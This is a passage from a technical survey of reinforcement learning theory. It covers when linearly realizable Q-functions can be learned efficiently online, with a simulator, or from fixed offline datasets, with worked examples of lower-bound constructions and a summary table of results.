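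That bound conflicts with the hard instance. Suppose there are 10²⁰ actions, the reference policy picks among them uniformly, η = 92 and ε = 0.001. This instance needs about 370 million features. A policy that almost always picks the rewarded action is worth 0.5 after the penalty. In the first 10¹⁹ rounds, the agent has at most about a one-in-ten chance of ever trying that action, and until it does, it loses about 0.5 per round. The bound's misspecification term is only about 0.0001 per round, and its other term is negligible over so many rounds. The exploration bonus is the likely cause of the conflict. Zanette and colleagues widen their confidence intervals by √k · ε_BE after k episodes to allow for misspecified data, but the bonus of Hong and colleagues has no term that grows like this.

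## Exactly realizable optimal Q-functions that still cannot be learned efficiently

The lower bounds in the previous section require a class that misses Q* by a small amount. Here, ε_Q = 0 and Q* is exactly linear in d features, with a separate weight vector for each of the H steps of an episode. The learner only has to find dH numbers, and it chooses its own data, either by acting in the environment or by querying a simulator. This is easy when the environment is deterministic, but with even a little randomness it can take exponentially many samples.

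### Deterministic systems

Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, study an agent with online access to an environment with deterministic transitions and rewards. Their algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, keeps all functions in F that are consistent with the data so far. In each state, the agent computes the highest value that any remaining function gives to each action, and takes the action with the largest such value.

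After the episode, the agent adds one constraint for each step. At the last step, Q* at the visited pair equals the observed reward. At an earlier step, Q* equals the reward plus the optimal value of the next state, which the agent may not know yet. That value must lie between the smallest and largest values that the remaining functions give to the next state, so Q* at the visited pair must lie in a matching interval. These constraints never exclude Q*.

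A state-action pair is settled if all remaining functions agree on its value, which must then be the true value because Q* is among them. After the last unsettled pair that the agent visits in an episode, it takes only actions with settled values. Each of these actions is optimal, because no other action in that state has a higher possible value, and an action's highest possible value is never below its true value. The agent therefore knows the exact value of the state that follows the unsettled pair, and the new constraint settles the pair.

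The feature vector of an unsettled pair can't be a linear combination of the feature vectors of pairs settled earlier at the same step, because the remaining functions would then already agree on the pair's value. The agent can therefore settle at most d such pairs per step. An episode without unsettled pairs is optimal, so at most dH episodes are suboptimal, regardless of the number of states and actions. For other classes, the eluder dimension replaces dH, and Wen and Van Roy prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer suboptimal episodes for every class of a given eluder dimension.

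The algorithm was tested on a chain of 50 states that gives a reward only if the agent moves right 49 times in a row. An agent that explores at random needs about 5.6 · 10¹⁴ episodes to find the reward. With 20 features per step, one of them Q* itself and most of the others random, the algorithm needed about 900 episodes, within its guaranteed limit of 1,000. The computation is also manageable with a linear class and few actions, because it consists of linear programs.

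The proof relies on exact equalities. With noisy rewards, the agent can never determine the value of a state-action pair exactly, so it has to pass estimates with some error back to earlier steps.

### An exponential lower bound with a simulator

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, show that a little noise can make planning exponentially hard. In their construction, transitions are deterministic and only the rewards at the last step are random. One action, a*, is optimal in every state, and the learner must find it.

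Each action a has a unit vector v_a. As in the constructions of the previous section, these vectors are nearly orthogonal, with inner products between −γ and γ. Here γ is at most 1/4 and is not the discount factor. The states form a tree, and each state records the actions taken so far. Taking a* gives an immediate reward and none afterwards. Repeating an earlier action also rules out any further reward. Any other action gives no reward and leads one level deeper. At the last level, wrong actions give a reward of 1 with a tiny probability of at most p, and otherwise 0.

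Q* is exactly linear with the weight vector p · (1, v_a*). The hard part is keeping it linear without revealing a*. The value of a wrong action must equal the value of taking a* one step later, so the features at a state must match those at the states that follow. Weisz and colleagues scale the features of every action at the next state as if that action were a*. The Bellman equation then holds for the true a*, and the features don't depend on which action is a*.

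At the first step, a* is better than every other action by at least 1/4. With γ = 1/4, the scale of these differences shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with each step, and p = 1.5^(−H)/3. Before the last level, querying a wrong action gives the learner no information about a*, and at the last level the simulator almost always returns 0. The learner must either guess a* or query the last level about 1/p times.

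With a trillion actions, d = 3,538 features and H = 70 steps, a learner needs at least 70 billion queries on average to guarantee a loss of at most 0.07. In general, the bound is exponential in d or H, whichever gives the smaller number. The large number of actions doesn't explain this by itself, because for single-step episodes a number of queries polynomial in d is enough, however many actions there are. If the rewards at the last level were not random, d reward observations would be enough to work out a*, in line with Wen and Van Roy's result.

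The same paper gives an upper bound for fitted value iteration with the experimental designs described earlier. Each backup multiplies the previous error by about 2 + √(2d), so the number of queries grows as (2d)^(H+1). The lower bound implies that no algorithm can entirely avoid this kind of growth, though the two bounds do not match exactly.

### A constant gap between actions

In that construction, the difference in value between the best action and the others (the suboptimality gap) becomes exponentially small late in the episode. One might therefore add the assumption that this gap is at least some constant in every state.

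With a simulator, this assumption makes the problem easy. The learner works backwards from the last step, estimating Q* by least squares from well-chosen queries. Estimates accurate to within half the gap identify the optimal actions, as in the recursive algorithm of the previous section. The learner then follows those actions and uses the returns to estimate Q* at earlier steps, so approximation error does not propagate backwards.

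*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that, with online access, a constant suboptimality gap does not guarantee efficient learning. The construction has m states and m actions, both numbered from 1 to m, and a terminal state. Each number i has a unit vector v_i, and distinct vectors have inner products between −1/4 and 1/4. Let p_ij = v_i·v_j + 1/2, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4 when i ≠ j.

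In state i, a wrong action j costs p_ij/2. With probability p_ij the agent then moves to state j, and otherwise it moves to the terminal state, where it earns nothing more. The right action a* pays v_i·v_a* + 1/2 and leads to the terminal state. At the last step, any action j pays p_ij (v_j·v_a*). Before the last step, the value of taking a wrong action j and then a* is

−p_ij/2 + p_ij (v_j·v_a* + 1/2) = p_ij (v_j·v_a*).

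The optimal Q-function is linear in the features p_ij v_j, with weight vector v_a*. The right action has value at least 1/4 and any wrong action has value at most 3/16, so the gap is at least 1/16.

Until the last step, rewards and transitions do not depend on a* unless the agent takes a*, so the agent can learn about a* only by taking it or by surviving to the last step. Suppose there are 100 steps and a trillion actions, which require 3,537 features. In each episode, the agent has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving to the last step, and an episode lasts at most four steps on average. If every action is equally likely to be a*, a billion episodes give the agent less than a 1% chance of learning anything about it.

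A local simulator, which can return only to visited states, removes the difficulty. The learner repeats each transition until it lands in a non-terminal state. This takes at most four attempts on average, so the learner reaches the last step after about 400 queries. The rewards of 3,537 actions at that step determine v_a*. In 2021, Gen Li and colleagues proved that local simulator access makes learning efficient whenever Q* is linear and the gap is constant.

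Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which online learning with a gap takes polynomially many samples. One is that no policy's loss is concentrated in states it rarely visits. The other, hypercontractivity, rules out features that are usually small along some direction but occasionally very large. In the hard problems, by contrast, the informative states are extremely rare.

### Why one equation per state is not enough

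Realizability gives the learner one equation for each state-action pair,

θ_h·φ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ max_a′ θ_{h+1}·φ(s′,a′) ],

where θ_h is the true weight vector for step h. Without the maximum, this would be a linear equation in the unknown weights, and a learner would need only about as many independent equations as there are weights. With the maximum, a transition to a known next state implies only that one of |A| linear equations holds, and the learner doesn't know which.

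In the problem of Wang and colleagues, such an equation can rule out very little. Each action j has a candidate weight vector v_j, which would be correct if j were the best action. Suppose the agent takes a wrong action i and observes the reward and the next state. For every j other than i, the best next action under v_j is j, and its predicted value makes the equation hold exactly. The observation therefore rules out only v_i.

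The Bellman optimality equation constrains the weights θ_{h+1} only through the value of the best action at the next state, and it applies only to the true weights. If the learner backs up a wrong guess for θ_{h+1}, realizability does not constrain the result, which may be far from linear.

Suppose that V* is also linear, with its own features ψ(s) and weights w. The Bellman equation then becomes θ·φ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[w·ψ(s′)], which has no maximum and only 2d unknowns per step. The weights must also satisfy w·ψ(s) = max_a θ·φ(s,a), but a learner that has the features of all states can check this without any data. In 2021, Du and colleagues proved that polynomially many online episodes are enough in this case, for any number of actions.

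*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that this result depends on linearity at every state. If Q* and V* are linear only at the states that the agent can reach, the number of queries needed is exponential again. A learner that knew which states are reachable could delete the others and learn efficiently, so finding out which states are reachable must itself be hard. In robotics, the set of reachable states can have a complicated shape, and features must encode that shape if they are to represent the values at unreachable states too. Weisz and colleagues therefore regard linearity at reachable states as the more realistic assumption.

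### Problems with few actions

The lower bounds with a trillion actions leave open whether problems with few actions are easier, but the few-actions bound in the same paper mostly answers this. If the number of features grows as n⁴ and the number of steps as n², n actions are enough to make the number of queries exponential in n. This holds if Q* is linear, and also if V* is, even with deterministic transitions and a simulator that accepts any state.

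The lower bound also rules out replacing a choice among |A| actions with log₂|A| binary choices as a general workaround. The intermediate states would need new features that keep the value function linear, and the lower bound implies that there is no general way to construct a small set of such features.

*On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) gives a query-efficient algorithm, TensorPlan, for a fixed number of actions, assuming that V* is linear and the learner has a local simulator. To handle the maximum in the Bellman equation, TensorPlan uses a product over actions. For a weight vector θ and a state s, let D_a(θ) be the reward of action a plus the expected predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of s. If θ is correct, D_a(θ) is zero for at least one action, so the product of D_a(θ) over all actions is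 zero. Expanding this product gives an equation that is linear in products of |A| weights, and there are about d^|A| such products.

TensorPlan keeps all weight vectors that satisfy the equations so far, picks the one with the highest predicted value at the start state, and uses simulations to check whether the product of D_a(θ) over actions is zero at the states it encounters. If the check fails, TensorPlan adds a new equation. Without noise, this can happen at most on the order of d^|A| times. If the check succeeds, taking an action with D_a(θ) = 0 at each state achieves the predicted value, which is at least the optimal value because the true weights are still in the set.

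To lose at most δ in value, TensorPlan needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^|A|. With ten features, ten steps and δ = 0.1, (dH/δ)^|A| is a million for two actions and 10³⁰ for ten. When V* is not linear, TensorPlan competes with the best deterministic policy whose value function is linear. Nobody knew an efficient way to carry out its computations when the paper appeared.

"TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound" extends TensorPlan to problems where Q* is linear, transitions are deterministic and rewards are noisy. It leaves open whether a learner needs exponentially many samples when Q* is linear, transitions are random and the number of actions is fixed.

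### Assumptions that make few samples enough

Under Bellman completeness, the backup Tf of any linear guess f is also linear in the features, even if the guess is wrong. The Bellman residual f − Tf is therefore linear too, so its average at a given step under a policy is the inner product of the policy's average feature vector and a vector that depends only on f. Once the agent has measured this average under d policies with linearly independent average feature vectors, it can predict the average under every other policy.

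Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues turned this idea into a general condition in 2017. For a given step, imagine a table with one row for each policy and one column for each function in F. Each cell holds the average Bellman residual of that function along the path of that policy. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table. (Their original definition lets the function choose the action at that step, which makes the cost grow with the number of actions.)

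When the Bellman rank is small, the agent can learn by picking the function with the highest predicted return and running its greedy policy. If the policy earns less than the prediction, the telescoping identity implies that the function has a nonzero average residual at some step. The agent then discards every function with a nonzero average residual under this policy at that step. Q* is never discarded, so the prediction never falls below the optimal return. Without noise, each round of discarding adds to the table a row that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so with rank M the agent needs at most MH rounds.

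Under linear Bellman completeness, the table of residuals has rank at most d. In Wang and colleagues' problem, the residual of candidate v_j is zero unless the agent takes action j or a*. At the first step, the table for these candidates is therefore nearly diagonal, and its rank is almost as large as the number of actions.

A linear MDP also has Bellman rank at most d. Exploration bonuses work there because the backup of any function is linear. In 2020, Jin and colleagues used them in an algorithm that is efficient in both samples and computation.

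Q^π-realizability also avoids the maximum, because the agent knows which policy it is running and can fit recorded returns by least squares without knowing which next action is best. With a simulator, the policy iteration method of Lattimore and colleagues uses polynomially many samples, and without misspecification its error can be made as small as desired. Online access makes this harder because recorded returns become outdated when the policy changes, and the agent may never see the same state again.

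Weisz, György and Szepesvári proved in 2023 that polynomially many online samples are nevertheless enough. They observed that the problem becomes close to a linear MDP if the agent uses a fixed rule to pass through states where all actions have nearly the same value under every policy, and treats the rest of the problem as the MDP. The agent has to learn which states to skip in this way.

An assumption about the features alone can also give polynomial bounds. In 2020, Shariff and Szepesvári proved such bounds for linear Q* when the feature vector of every state-action pair is a weighted average of the feature vectors of a small core set. Every estimate is then a weighted average of the estimates in the core set, as with state aggregation, so errors can't grow through extrapolation.

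### Few samples but too much computation

Several of these results assume unlimited computing power. The agent has to search the functions it has not yet ruled out for the one with the highest predicted return, which is in general a hard optimization problem even for linear classes. The online algorithms for Bellman completeness and low Bellman rank have this problem, as does the 2023 algorithm for Q^π-realizability.

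Du and colleagues showed that a learner needs only polynomially many samples when both Q* and V* are linear. However, Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that the computation can take more than polynomial time, and a 2023 result raised this lower bound to exponential time. Both lower bounds assume standard conjectures in complexity theory.

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies agnostic policy learning, in which the learner competes with the best policy in a set Π. It assumes that the function class contains Q^π for every π in Π. If Π contains an optimal policy, this assumption is stronger than Q*-realizability and weaker than Q^π-realizability.

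When Π is the set of greedy policies of a second linear class, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in Π is NP-hard, even with two actions and a simulator. The proof encodes logical formulas as MDPs, so an algorithm that quickly finds good policies could also quickly find truth values that satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible. For softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score, the running time is exponential in roughly d^(1/3) if no randomized algorithm can solve the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

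By contrast, if the class contains Q^π for every policy, a learner with a simulator can be efficient in both samples and computation. Policy iteration needs this stronger assumption because its intermediate policies may lie outside Π. These hardness results are worst-case, over MDPs that encode logical formulas, and do not show that typical problems are hard.

### Efficient algorithms for deterministic transitions

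Two algorithms from 2026 are efficient in samples and computation with online access if transitions are deterministic. Rewards and start states may be random, so the agent may never see the same state twice. Many simulated control tasks fit this description because their only randomness is in the starting position.

The frozen policy iteration algorithm of Ke and colleagues assumes Q^π-realizability. For each step of the episode, the agent keeps a dataset of state-action pairs and the returns that followed them. A new pair is covered if its features are close enough to a combination of those in the dataset for least squares to predict its value accurately. The agent takes an uncovered action if the state has one, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

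After each episode, the agent finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action, adds that state-action pair to the dataset with the return that followed, and discards the rest of the episode. In every later state of the episode, all actions were already covered, and the agent freezes its choice in such states by using only the data it had when the state first became covered. Since transitions are deterministic, taking the recorded action again would lead through the same states and the same frozen choices. The recorded return therefore remains a valid sample for every later policy, even though the agent can't go back and repeat the measurement.

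The agent loses more than ε in at most order d²H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. On two small control tasks with hand-built features, Ke and colleagues found that the algorithm did better with freezing. The argument fails for random transitions, because a single episode shows only one of the paths that can follow an action, and the others may lead through states that the data do not cover. Ke and colleagues leave that case open. An algorithm that Mhammedi published in 2025 handles random transitions but relies on an oracle for a classification problem that can be NP-hard.

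Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, do the same for linear Bellman completeness. Their algorithm first explores one step at a time, looking for policies that together cover every reachable direction in feature space. To find a new direction, it sets the reward to the component of the features along an uncovered direction and maximizes that reward with fitted Q-iteration.

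The invented reward has no noise and the transitions are deterministic, so least squares recovers each backup exactly in the directions that the data cover, without the errors that would otherwise grow from step to step. If the resulting policy reaches features outside the covered directions often enough, the algorithm adds a direction, which can happen at most d times per step.

In a second phase, the algorithm estimates the weights of the true reward function and plans with the estimated rewards. It does not estimate Q-functions directly from noisy returns because, under completeness, their weights can be extremely large even when their values are small, and guarantees for noisy regression depend on the size of the weights. Both phases need only a way to find the action with the highest linear score in a state, which is easy when there are few actions. A 2025 algorithm by Wu, Sekhari and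 colleagues for the same setting must additionally optimize over the features of all states and actions.

Golowich and Moitra gave an algorithm for random transitions in 2024, but its complexity is exponential in the number of actions, so it is efficient only when there are few actions. Mhammedi and colleagues still described the general case as open in July 2026, and it appears to have remained open through December 2026.

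The table assumes linear features and ε_Q = 0, and "polynomial" means polynomial in d, H and the inverse of the allowed loss.

| Assumption | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q* linear, transitions and rewards deterministic | online | at most dH suboptimal episodes; polynomial computation if there are few actions |
| Q* linear | simulator | exponential samples, even if the number of actions grows only polynomially with d and H |
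| Q* linear, constant gap | full or local simulator | polynomial samples |
| Q* linear, constant gap | online | exponential samples if there are exponentially many actions |
| V* linear, fixed number of actions | local simulator | polynomial samples, with a degree that grows with the number of actions; no efficient computation known |
| Q* and V* linear at all states | online, all features known in advance | polynomial samples; exponential computation in the worst case |
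| Q^π linear for every policy | full or local simulator | polynomial samples and computation |
| Q^π linear for every policy | online | polynomial samples; polynomial computation if transitions are deterministic, otherwise open |
| Q^π linear only for policies in a given set | simulator | NP-hard computation for greedy policies |
| Low Bellman rank | online | polynomial samples; no efficient computation known in general |
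| Linear Bellman completeness | online | polynomial samples; polynomial computation if transitions are deterministic or actions are few, otherwise open |
| Linear MDP | online | polynomial samples and computation |

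## Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the only data are a record of past decisions, such as a hospital's files or the logs of a recommender system. The learner has n tuples, drawn independently from the data distribution ν, and has to return a policy without trying it out. The result therefore depends on assumptions about the class F and coverage.

### What completeness buys

Suppose F is Bellman complete and the data cover every policy, in the sense that no policy at any step visits a state-action pair more than C times as often as the data contain it. Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration, run for enough rounds, then loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return, 1/(1−γ), with probability at least 1−δ, if n is of order

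C log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

With C = 10, a million functions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 170 million tuples, up to a constant factor. It does not depend explicitly on the number of states.

If F is only approximately complete, the inherent Bellman error ε_BE adds to the noise in each fit. A least-squares fit then has a root-mean-square error on the data of order ε_BE + √(log(|F|/δ)/n)/(1−γ). Moving from the data to the states that some policy visits costs a factor of √C, and errors accumulate through the backups as before, so the loss is of order

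√C/(1−γ)² · ( ε_BE + √(log(|F|/δ)/n)/(1−γ) ).

More data shrinks only the second term. With C = 10, γ = 0.9 and the usual constant of 2, the factor on ε_BE is about 630, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a maximum of 10 requires ε_BE to be below about 0.0016. Chen and Jiang measure ε_BE as an average over the data, so F's failure to fit a backup counts for less at state-action pairs that are rare in the data.

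Completeness does not make up for poor coverage. Chen and Jiang show that in the tree with one leaf slightly better than the rest, a learner still needs exponentially many samples even if F contains Q*, a helper class contains every backup, and the learner can choose the data distribution. Good coverage is still possible in many problems with a huge number of states. If a few hidden states generate all the observations, and the observations are Markov, some mixture of policies gives a C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. For a robot that sees camera images of a maze with 100 positions and has four actions, some mixture gives a C of at most 400.

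### The conjecture that realizability is not enough

Completeness is the harder assumption to defend, because adding functions to F can break it. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that completeness cannot simply be replaced by Q*-realizability. They could not prove the conjecture, but they showed why the usual kinds of proof would fail.

Lower-bound proofs normally use a list of exponentially many candidate MDPs, one of which is the true one. That is too few here, because a learner that knows a list of N candidates can build F and a helper class from it, and then needs only about C log N samples, up to factors for ε and the horizon. The list must therefore be so long that even log N is huge. The transitions must also be stochastic. If each state-action pair has only one possible next state, the double-sampling bias disappears and the learner can minimize the Bellman residual directly, so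 realizability and coverage are enough.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's only real choice in their problem comes at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W, which gives a reward of 3γ/8 at every step. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a very large set of middle states, and the states in this subset are called planted. A planted state leads to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to Y, which gives no reward. An unplanted state leads to Z or to Y. The true problem belongs to one of two families, and the learner has to find out which.

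| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Best first action | 1 | 2 |

The dataset contains the start state, all the middle states equally often, and W, X and Y. It contains no actions taken in Z and doesn't need them, because no policy reaches an unplanted state. The coverage coefficient is 16.

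A random middle state leads to X with probability 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8 in family 1 and 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8 in family 2. In both families, it leads to Z with probability 3/8 and to Y with probability 1/2. Single transitions therefore have the same distribution in both families. The rewards in W, X and Y are also the same, and the data never include the reward in Z. The learner could tell the families apart only from repeated visits to the same middle state, for example by how often it leads to X twice, but with a large number of middle states the learner almost never sees one twice.

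Knowing F does not help the learner identify the planted states, because Q* is constant across the middle states within each family. In family 1, a planted state has value 1/4 · γ/(1−γ), and an unplanted state has the same value, 3/4 · 1/3 · γ/(1−γ). The two values are also equal in family 2. F therefore needs only two functions to contain Q* for every MDP in both families. It also contains Q^π for every policy π, because only the first action matters.

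Foster and colleagues prove that any learner with fewer than about |S|^(1/3) samples has a loss proportional to 1/(1−γ). With 10¹⁵ states and γ = 0.9, a learner with 5,000 tuples loses at least 0.25 on average in some of these problems, where choosing the wrong action loses about 1. An agent that can act in the environment has a much easier task, because it can take action 2 about fifty times and count how often it reaches X.

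The large number of possible planted subsets makes the problem hard and also keeps the class from being complete. In a family 2 problem, backing up the Q-function of family 1 gives 1/2 · γ/(1−γ) at planted states and 1/6 · γ/(1−γ) at the others. A class that contains this backup for every possible subset needs exponentially many functions in the number of middle states. This exponential count also lets the construction get past Chen and Jiang's first obstacle, because the logarithm of the number of candidate MDPs is proportional to the number of states.

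Earlier lower bounds for offline data assumed a weaker form of coverage, where the data span every direction of a linear feature space but don't include every state. Foster and colleagues point out that those constructions have deterministic transitions, so full coverage would make them easy. Their own construction has, in a sense, too much coverage, because the data include states that no policy can reach.

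A dataset that someone recorded by running policies could not contain unreachable states. For such data, Foster and colleagues replace Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states, and repeat this L times. Unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and only the last layer leads to Z. Every state is now reachable, but a policy reaches Z with a probability of only about 2^−L, so the data hardly ever show its reward. The number of samples must then be at least of order

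min{ |S|^(1/3)/(log |S|)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

One way around the lower bound is to assume better data coverage. Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, start from a class of functions that are constant on groups of state-action pairs. If such a class contains Q*, fitted Q-iteration converges to Q*, as it does with state aggregation.

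An arbitrary class F does not have this form. We could round the values of all its functions to multiples of a small number and group together the state-action pairs on which every rounded function is constant, but the number of groups can grow exponentially with |F|. For two functions, it is at most the square of the number of rounded values. With values between 0 and 10 rounded to the nearest 0.1, this limit is about 10,000 groups.

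Their algorithm, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), therefore compares the functions two at a time. For a pair f and f′, it builds the groups on which both are constant, fits the backup of f with a function that is constant on these groups, and records how far f is from the fit. f's score is the largest such distance over all f′. BVFT returns the function with the lowest score.

When f is Q*, the groups can represent it and its backup is Q* itself, so the distance is near zero against every opponent. When f is wrong, one of its opponents is Q*. The groups for that comparison can represent Q*, so Q* is the only function that equals its own fitted backup, and f gets a clearly positive score. Comparisons between two wrong functions can go either way, but they don't matter.

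If the class misses Q* by ε_Q at worst, BVFT's loss is at most

(4 + 8√C) ε_Q/(1−γ)² + ε/(1−γ)

with a number of samples of order C² log(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸), up to logarithmic factors. This is an agnostic guarantee in terms of ε_Q, with no mention of ε_BE. The price in data is enormous. In the example with 170 million tuples for fitted Q-iteration, the formula for BVFT gives about 10¹⁵. The number of groups accounts for a factor of 1/ε², and the usual cost of estimation accounts for the other 1/ε².

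The coverage condition is also stronger. It requires that, for every state-action pair, reachable or not, the probability of moving to a state s′ be at most a constant times the frequency of s′ in the data. C is the product of this constant and a second one, which ensures that the data contain every action in every state often enough. In the problem of Foster and colleagues, the condition fails because the unplanted states lead to Z with probability at least 1/2 and the data never contain Z. If the data did contain Z, the learner could identify the family from its reward, which is either 1/3 or 1.

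The condition excludes large deterministic environments, because each state that follows some state-action pair must make up at least a fixed fraction of the data, which limits the number of such states. In deterministic environments, however, the learner can minimize the Bellman residual directly with ordinary coverage. BVFT is more useful where transitions spread out over many states, for example when a few hidden states generate all the observations.

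BVFT needs the stronger condition because grouping changes the dynamics. Each group mixes the transitions of all its members, including unreachable ones, and errors propagate through the resulting process, which may visit states that no policy visits in the real one. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem extends beyond BVFT. When a learner evaluates a fixed policy assuming only realizability, coverage in the grouped process determines how much data it needs, and this coverage can worsen exponentially with the horizon even if C is small.

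Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues also settle whether complete trajectories would help, a question that Foster and colleagues left open. Complete trajectories would help in the simple problem above, because a recorded trajectory that begins with action 2 passes only through planted states. The 2024 paper gives a general way to remove this advantage, which is to insert many layers with an extra action that sends the agent to a random state of the next layer. A policy that takes this action half the time almost always takes it at least once, and the end of the trajectory then carries no information about its beginning.

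### Density ratios and partial completeness

The learner can also replace the helper class for backups with a class W of weights, which lets it estimate average Bellman residuals without squaring them. W must then contain the density ratios d^π/ν of an optimal policy and of the greedy policies of F.

The learner still needs a way to choose W. In Foster and colleagues' problem, the ratio for a policy that takes action 2 is positive at planted states and zero at unplanted ones, so W would need a function for every possible set of planted states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) describes completeness and assumptions about a second function class as equally strong. The assumptions differ, however, and the learner may know more about which states its policies visit than about backups.

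*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2022) keeps a single class F and uses a number β to measure the mismatch between F and its backups, with β = 0 if F is complete. The paper's error bounds depend on β but contain no ε_BE term, so they go to zero with more data if F is realizable.

In a simple version of the idea, the method subtracts the best fit's squared error from that of f. With F as its own helper class and unlimited data, it measures ‖f − Tf‖² − ‖g − Tf‖², where g is the member of F closest to Tf and the norm is the root-mean-square over the data. If the distance from Tf to F is always at most a fraction β < 1 of the residual ‖f − Tf‖, this difference is at least (1 − β²)‖f − Tf‖². It is zero for Q* and positive for every function with a nonzero residual, so the method still finds Q*, though it needs more data as β grows.

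In the two-state example where fitted value iteration diverges, the estimate (1, 2) at γ = 0.95 has the backup (1.9, 1.9) and a mean squared residual of 0.41. The function in F closest to this backup is (1.14, 2.28), with a mean squared error of 0.361, so β² is 0.88 and the method measures only 12% of the squared residual. That is enough to identify the correct weight of zero. At γ = 5/6, the closest function is the estimate (1, 2) itself, so β = 1 and the method cannot distinguish between weights.

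### When the data cover only the optimal policy

All these results assume that the data cover every policy. Records of real decisions rarely do, because people avoid actions they expect to be bad. A more realistic assumption is that the data cover an optimal policy. The learner would then use pessimism, preferring policies that the data support over policies whose apparent value may be an error.

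Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that this is not enough even if F is both Q*-realizable and Bellman complete. With a class of just four functions and a constant coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, a learner needs at least on the order of

(1/ε) · min{ √|S|, 1/gap² }

samples to get within ε of optimal, where the gap is the suboptimality gap. Since the number of states can be arbitrarily large and the gap arbitrarily small, there is no bound in terms of C, H and log |F|.

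Each episode in their construction has three steps. First, the agent chooses between u and v. One leads to a random state in group A and the other to a random state in group B, where each group has m states. The choice that leads to A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. The choice that leads to B gives a reward of 1 with a slightly higher probability, 1/2 + Δ. Next, every state in A leads to a final state s_A and every state in B to a final state s_B, with no reward. In the final state, the agent chooses among x, y and z, and one of x and y is always a trap.

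| | z | The trap | The other of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| s_B | 1 | −2 | 0 |

There are four families of problems, since either u or v can lead to B, and either x or y can be the trap. Within each family, the assignment of the 2m middle states to the two groups varies. The policy that collected the data chose u and v equally often and always chose z at the end. The optimal policy goes to B and takes z. Its return is 3/2 + Δ, and its coverage coefficient is 2.

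Under optimal play, s_A and s_B are both worth 1, so Q* equals 1 at every middle state, whatever its group. A class of four functions, one for each family, therefore contains every possible Q*. The class is also complete, because backing up any of its functions from the last step gives 1 at every middle state, and backing that up gives the correct values at the start.

The learner never sees x or y, so it can't tell which one is the trap. Choosing between them at random at s_A gives an average reward of −1/2, so it does best to take z in both final states. It then has to reach s_B, but the data contain little information about whether u or v leads there. The learner can detect the difference of Δ between the rewards at the start, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or find a middle state that appears both as the result of u or v and as the origin of a move to s_A or s_B, which takes about √m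 samples. If it can do neither, it guesses, and half of the time it ends up in s_A with a loss of 1 + Δ.

For example, with a trillion states in each group and Δ = 0.0001, the bound of Liu and colleagues implies that a learner with 100,000 tuples from each of the three steps still loses at least 0.4 on average, out of 1.5. The factor 1/ε in the general bound comes from an extra start state that leads to this problem with probability 4ε and otherwise to a dead end without rewards, so most of the data are useless. Liu and colleagues also insert reshuffling layers, as Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues do, to show that even with full trajectories, the number required is exponential in H unless √|S| or 1/gap² is smaller.

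A learner that confuses two actions whose values differ by Δ ordinarily loses only about Δ, but here it loses about 1/2. The Q* values of u and v are defined under optimal play afterwards, and the optimal action after a move to A never appears in the data.

### Estimation and decision

Liu and colleagues conclude that offline learning involves two separate difficulties. The learner must first use the data to find a set of plausible candidates for Q*, then choose a policy that does well whichever candidate is right.

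To make this precise, let M range over all models whose optimal Q-function is in the plausible set, let π_M be the optimal policy in M, and let J_M(π) be the return of π in M. Let E_M be the largest squared average residual, along π_M, that any plausible function has in M. For a number λ > 0, the learner chooses a policy π̂, possibly a random mixture of policies, to minimize

max over M of [ J_M(π_M) − J_M(π̂) − λE_M ].

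Call the minimum D, the decision complexity. The true MDP is one of the models, so the bracket for it is at most D, and hence

loss ≤ D + λE,

where E is the value of E_M for the true MDP. E is the estimation error, and more data reduce it. If F is complete, it is of order C/n for the optimal policy's C, up to factors of H and log |F|. In the problem with four families, the learner cannot rule out any of the four functions, but they differ along the optimal path only by Δ in the first step, so E is at most Δ². The trouble lies entirely in D, since for each first action there is a plausible model in which it is a bad mistake.

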